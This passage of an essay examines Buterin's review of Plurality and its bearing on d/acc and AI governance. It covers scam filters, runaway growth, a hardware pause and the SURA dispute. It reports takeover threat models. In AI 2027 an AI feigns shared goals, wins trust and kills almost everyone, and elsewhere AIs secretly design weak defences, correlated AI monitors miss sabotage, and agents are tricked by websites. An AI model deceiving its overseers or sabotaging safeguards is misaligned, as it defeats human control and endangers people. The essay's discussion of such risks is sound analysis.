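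The same mathematics also supports giving experts more weight. Under the best rule for combining independent judgements, someone who is right 90% of the time gets more than five times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. Weyl accepts this in theory, but he thinks a society can agree more easily on which people tend to think alike than on which people know more. One can keep expertise out of the voting rule for this reason and still believe that some ideas are better than others.

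Prediction markets avoid the quarrel over who knows more by judging forecasts against results. This works only for questions that events eventually answer. Many political disputes, such as how much privacy people should give up for safety, can't be settled this way. Buterin sees a real tension between the two outlooks but thinks designers can still combine their methods.

### Tools without the outlook

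Buterin also finds that "the Plurality vibe" covers ideas with little logical connection. Someone could believe that healthy relationships are important without believing that a voting rule should measure how closely voters are linked. Someone could also want pairwise funding to support a better United Nations and still think that great works of art come from a single author.

He traces some of this looseness to the number of authors. Puja Ohlhaver, for instance, wrote the sections on virtual reality and brain-to-brain communication and much of the work on discounting votes from connected people, and her interests differ from Weyl's and Tang's. But he does not consider it a fatal flaw, since nineteenth-century liberalism also combined different ideas, democracy and markets, and plenty of people today like one and distrust the other.

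Some of the variety is also deliberate, because Weyl and Tang recommend different methods for different scales. They favour rich conversation in small groups and reformed markets across the widest social distances, where they prefer such markets to a global government. Buterin compares this to a saying Nassim Taleb likes to quote, about being a libertarian in national politics and a socialist at home.

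If people can take the tools without the philosophy, they can also test each tool on its own. Community Notes could reduce the spread of false posts even if Simmel were wrong about where individuality comes from. But one tool's success is little evidence about the others.

### Billionaires and states

Buterin's final doubt is about using Plurality as a guide to politics. The philosophy implies that a group deserves support if it differs from whatever already dominates, because it contributes something new. One could therefore argue for supporting billionaires because nation-states all work in much the same way, or for more active states because like-minded billionaires run the world. Buterin expects people to pick whichever argument suits their existing feelings.

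More data would not settle the question, because the answer depends on which similarities someone chooses to measure. States all tax and legislate, but their languages and laws are very different. Billionaires share an interest in low taxes but disagree about much else.

In his 2022 essay, Weyl asked whether Plurality was "underspecified". He worried that pluralists might stand for nothing definite, and that technically skilled elites could write rules that look neutral but favor them. He hoped that rules designed for one model of society would also do well under others, leaving a small family of rules that all pluralists preferred to the alternatives. The choice within that family can still decide who wins. For example, the bloc of 60 voters wins under pairwise voting but loses under the square-root rule.

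Weyl's condition that groups must answer to their members makes Plurality less ambiguous than Buterin suggests. A democratic state meets this condition, at least in principle, whereas billionaires need not answer to anyone else for how they use their fortunes. The condition therefore favours democratic states over billionaires, but that argument depends on a commitment to democracy, and valuing diversity adds little to it. Plurality does rule out some things, such as a single planner for the whole of society, but people need another principle to choose between rivals that both claim to add variety.

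Buterin calls Plurality an "intuition pump", a way of prompting ideas, and recommends it as a complement to people's existing frameworks rather than a substitute for them.

### Where he would start

Buterin is most hopeful about experiments in social media, blockchain ecosystems and local government. On X, he would add prediction markets to Community Notes so that skilled bettors could quickly flag posts likely to receive a note. Ethereum's public funding could use Plural methods to limit collusion and reward cooperation between competing projects. He suggests testing local decision-making first in places like universities, which resemble small cities with highly educated residents. He also mentions anti-fraud software and publicly funded news.

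Weyl and Tang are warier than Buterin of using blockchain communities to test new institutions. *From ⿻ to Reality* describes the users as mostly young, male and technically skilled, and perhaps too few and too similar to fully test new market institutions. Participants in Taiwan's digital projects vary more in age, politics and religion. A voting rule that works among Ethereum developers could fail in a town whose residents disagree about schools, housing and immigration.

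## How does Plurality bear on AI and d/acc?

Buterin's review names d/acc in only one passage, which is about the anti-fraud software on his list of experiments. In May 2024 Google announced that Android phones would analyse calls as they happened and warn people who seemed to be talking to a scammer. Buterin called this exactly the kind of technology he had been advocating. AI is helping scammers improve faster than many people can adapt, and people he knows have lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to scams. He also liked the design's privacy, because the phone does all the analysis itself and reports nobody to the police.

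Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, thought the feature could gradually lead to something more oppressive. Keeping the data on the phone does not remove that danger, because the software's maker can use a routine update to make it listen for things other than scams. Buterin cites the political scientist Henry Farrell's general point that modern information technology gives its creators continuing power over its users.

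### Who decides what counts as a threat?

Weyl prefers a Taiwanese app called Message Checker. It reads incoming message notifications on the user's phone and has separate filters for web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours, which the user can switch on or off individually. Buterin calls this granular freedom of exit: a person can refuse one part of a system and keep the rest. He would build it into the phone's operating system and let companies and non-profits offer competing filters. If one filter treated information about transgender care as dangerous, people who objected could switch it off and still be protected from scams. Software companies tend to lock their customers in, so he also wants wider institutions that push them to allow this kind of exit.

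An off switch protects people less than it seems to. Most people keep their phone's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults still has a lot of influence. A phone scammer can also talk a victim into turning the warning off. And an off switch works only when the consequences of a choice fall mainly on the person making it. Nobody can opt out of an epidemic, so for biological threats someone has to decide for everyone.

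d/acc needs something like Plurality. In his January 2025 essay, Buterin writes that d/acc should not help a small elite to judge right and wrong for everybody. A defensive tool with a central list of threats would fail that test. His 2023 essay partly anticipated this point. As well as discussing information defence, it has a section on social technology "beyond the 'defense' framing", which covers tools such as Polis that help well-meaning people find agreement. In the review, Buterin connects the two ideas in a single remark, saying that anti-fraud software raises a political question about what counts as a threat and that Plurality can help to answer it.

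Buterin does not say how. One possibility is to use bridging to choose the defaults, so that a category of warning is switched on only if people who usually disagree both want it. A filter for fake bank calls would win such a vote, but one aimed at one side of a culture war probably would not. People would have to vote on categories and leave individual cases to software, because a scam can succeed long before raters could agree.

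Near the end of the review, Buterin writes that Plurality offers many ideas about which powerful technologies people develop, in what order and with what properties. This is d/acc's central question, although he does not use the name there.

### When a small lead becomes a large one

Groups can make such decisions together only while none of them is strong enough to ignore the rest. Buterin worries that very fast technological growth could end that balance. Small differences between groups stay small if growth is steady, but if growth is super-exponential, meaning the percentage rate itself rises, a small lead becomes proportionally larger and eventually one group overtakes everything else.

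A simple case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each group grows at a rate equal to the square of its size:

dx/dt = x², which gives x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t)

Under the squared formula (dx/dt = x²), a group that starts at 1 reaches 10 by time 0.9, while a rival that starts at 1.1 reaches 110. The rival's 10% lead has become a lead of eleven to one. Under ordinary exponential growth (dx/dt = x), the rival would still be 10% ahead. The squared formula soon reaches infinity, so it can describe only a limited stretch of real growth.

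However, the lead in time stays constant, with the smaller group reaching each size about 0.09 time units after the larger one. How much the leader can do with that short head start does change.

Buterin discusses technology in general, using the example of the Industrial Revolution, which did away with guilds and extended family ties while making societies much richer. He thinks Plurality could survive where the guilds did not, because it has tools for handling what Weyl calls increasing returns, where success makes further success easier. These tools include democratic funding of public goods, which would spread some of the gains, and property rules that would give people only partial ownership of anything very powerful they build.

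He does not say how much sharing this would take, but the example allows an estimate. Suppose a rule pools a fixed share of everyone's new gains and divides the pool equally. When two groups are nearly the same size, the share must be about half to stop the lead from widening. By the time one has 110 and the other 10, about 15% is enough, because even a small part of the leader's gains is large compared with what the other group has. These figures depend on the growth formula, but the amount needed is much larger than an ordinary charitable contribution.

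Enforcement gets harder as the required share falls. A group eleven times stronger than its nearest rival can refuse to pay, move elsewhere or rewrite the rule. Quadratic funding cannot help here, because it distributes money that someone has already agreed to give. Partial ownership needs a court or government that the owner cannot overrule. Buterin's answer is therefore plausible if the rules are in place while competitors are still similar in strength, but weak if they come later. He does not discuss who would impose the rules.

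### Liability and a pause button

Buterin's January 2025 essay comes closer to an answer for AI by proposing legal liability for AI's users, deployers and developers. Courts could then respond to actual harm without a regulator having to decide in advance which models are dangerous. But liability does little about the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage and such a disaster might leave no one alive to sue.

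If liability proved too weak, he would add a "soft pause" built into industrial AI hardware. It would let the world cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to gain time to prepare. In his sketch, each large AI machine would contain a chip that needs weekly approval from three international bodies. Each approval would cover every machine, so the bodies could not stop a rival's computers and leave a favourite's running.

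People can ignore a scam filter like Message Checker without hurting anyone else, but a pause fails if the leading laboratory can opt out. Buterin accepts an all-or-nothing rule and limits the danger by dividing control among several bodies and giving them only the power to stop. The scheme is also well timed, because the chips would be in place before anyone had a decisive lead. The obvious obstacle is getting rival governments to agree.

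A month later, in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, he described how people and AI could govern together. People would carefully answer a few questions, and many competing AIs would try to predict their answers and extend them to thousands of similar cases. AI-written Community Notes already work in a roughly similar way.

### Could defence hold against a superintelligence?

In July 2025 Buterin applied d/acc to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In its darker ending, a company, OpenBrain, builds an AI far more capable than people and wrongly believes that it shares human goals. The AI wins the trust of the company and the government, then kills almost everyone. Buterin accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument but doubted that the AI would succeed so easily. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the world's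 fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with air filters and sensors by then. He preferred to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", and he wanted people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that sometimes there is no choice. Societies catch murderers, for example, because they cannot put everyone in body armour. He agreed that a friendly AI of similar strength could foil any particular attack, such as a bioweapon, but he expected the leader to have bought up or outmanoeuvred its rivals by then. A six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome, which is the runaway-growth problem again. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another, but at least one of them would still need a trustworthy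 AI, and he thought making it trustworthy would set that company back more than three months.

The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a different difficulty in the same discussion. In the scenario, AI would also design the defences, and the best AIs all belong to one hostile coalition, so they could secretly design poor ones. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, answered that people could ask human experts to list promising defences and become suspicious if the AI had missed the best ideas. He added that taking over the world and building physical defences would both take years, so six months might not be decisive. Kokotajlo doubted that people inside the company would agree on what counted as suspicious. He argued that OpenAI could neglect good ideas for limiting its own power without its critics ever agreeing that this proved bad intent.

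Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who had not yet read the essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began to encourage them. His point was that nobody may have a strong enough reason to build a defence first, even when it is technically possible. This is a serious problem for d/acc. Public funding for defensive tools is a natural response, but quadratic funding would help only if enough donors saw the danger beforehand.

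Demski also observed that even hundreds of companies might train their AIs with similar methods and data. This matters for the same reason that independence matters in the square-root rule for voting. Suppose each of five AIs has a 20% chance of missing a piece of sabotage. All five miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their failures are independent, but once in five if they are effectively copies. A world with many AI companies may therefore be much less plural than it looks, and d/acc needs defenders that fail in different ways as well as having different owners.

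Despite his objections, Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin on several points. He accepted that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier under Buterin's assumptions, that more time would leave more room for defence, and that building a single dominant AI should not be the only plan. But he saw international regulation of AI development as the main protection, because he thinks attackers generally have the advantage with AI.

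### The dispute over "plan C"

In late 2026, Buterin disagreed with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised a strategy he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to Alexander, as quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA holds that, whether or not rivals carry on, safety-minded companies must stop building advanced AI, their employees should quit and countries should restrict AI.

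Alexander's first choice, plan A, is a pause that everyone joins. But he thinks it will probably fail, and that many of the good outcomes still available depend on a fallback, plan C. In Buterin's summary of plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), safety-minded companies race to build a lead. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they pause together to work on aligning one system with human values, then release it at the last moment before their less careful rivals catch up. Alexander fears that SURA would take the careful people out of the race and ruin plan C.

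Buterin objects that plan C is functionally the same as cruder calls for one side to win the AI race. Both amount to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys" and that we should therefore build it first. He cites Alexander's own earlier writing on "asymmetric" weapons, which work better for people who are right. Logical argument is asymmetric because good evidence favours the truth, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks racing is like violence in this respect. People on both sides of a conflict usually have some reason to believe they are right, so he wants rules that would still be good if everyone followed them.

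Plan C looks much worse by that standard. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin warns that several laboratories following it could see one another's faster progress or weaker safeguards as threats, even though all claimed to be protecting the public. The leading laboratory would also have to keep control under intense pressure and be right that its system could be aligned.

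In a reply partly reproduced in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that he too prefers bargains in which everybody gains, and he accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. But he does not think a failed bargain obliges the better side to surrender. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

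Pace thinks these analogies leave out the central fact that the supposedly better side is building the same dangerous thing. He imagines a Mexican militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would hardly reward the militia. Pace and Alexander are partly arguing about how hard alignment is. Pace's example fits best if superintelligence is likely to escape anyone's control, and Alexander's if the builder's intentions and care make a large difference.

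The growth example suggests another weakness in plan C. If the leading companies are six months ahead and stop improving their systems while a rival continues, the rival will catch up in six months. That leaves them at most six months for the final safety work, however dominant they look. Alexander can answer that six months is better than none, but every step that extends the lead also brings the dangerous moment closer, unless it slows the rivals down.

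*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends an option between stopping for good and racing. In this conditional pause, one company stops research on more capable AI, moves its staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The company would lose part of its lead but keep the fallback that Alexander wants to protect. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that plan A may well fail and considers this the strongest point in the essay, but he expects reasonable forms of SURA to improve the chances of both plans.

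Buterin's own alternative draws heavily on d/acc. EconoTimes reports that he would distribute defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage, and that he suggests a "transparent sandbox" in which different jurisdictions physically hold separate parts of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. No single organisation could then control the whole model. This resembles the review's idea of partial ownership, but it would be easier to enforce than a promise to share profits because the owner would need the other holders' cooperation. A laboratory would still have to give up control first.

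He is also sympathetic to open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, whose models anyone can download and run. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his argument that these models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. Attackers get access too, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so his argument depends on defenders making better use of the models than attackers do. He adds that a national plan for sharing AI wealth could leave most people outside that country without any legally binding claim to it. That objection also applies to the basic income that Technocracy promises.

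### Smaller AI under local control

Buterin set out a more positive picture in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), published on the Civic AI website. He wants AI to be "a bicycle for the mind" that the person still steers, rather than a car in which the passenger falls asleep. He also wants AI agents to have limited authority. Someone who wants an agent to buy coffee should not give it the key to all their money, because a website might trick it. Larger payments should need approval from a person or perhaps from a separate AI model.

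He also describes how AI could let more people take part in decisions. Large groups often cannot decide matters that involve secrets, because too many people would learn them. Cryptography might allow an AI model of each participant to examine the secret information inside a sealed computation and output only a decision. If this worked, a broad panel could help judge a dangerous AI capability without publishing the details. But the participants would have to trust that the models represented them well, and they could not inspect the evidence to check.

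Buterin's main cultural worry is that a few models, trained on much the same data, will pull the world in one direction. He jokes that the twenty or so leading models are really more like three. Weyl and Tang object to Technocracy on similar grounds, and Demski describes the same problem in defenders that all fail together. As one remedy, Buterin suggests making it normal for people and communities to adjust models for themselves. He also likes using AI to translate between communities with different ways of speaking, which can help them cooperate without becoming alike.

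Audrey Tang has been developing a related approach, Civic AI, with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green. They propose small AI systems that serve particular communities, whose members can inspect, correct and switch off the systems. This extends granular freedom of exit from a phone filter to an AI system, since a town could reject one assistant without giving up AI. Tang and Green offer the approach as a complement to aligning the most powerful models. It could not replace that work, because a town that can switch off its own assistant still has no control over a superintelligence run by someone else.

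Buterin concedes that AI of this kind is harder to scale to "$10 trillion within two years". Investors who want the fastest growth will therefore tend to fund something else, and local systems will probably need public or philanthropic money to stay close to the frontier.
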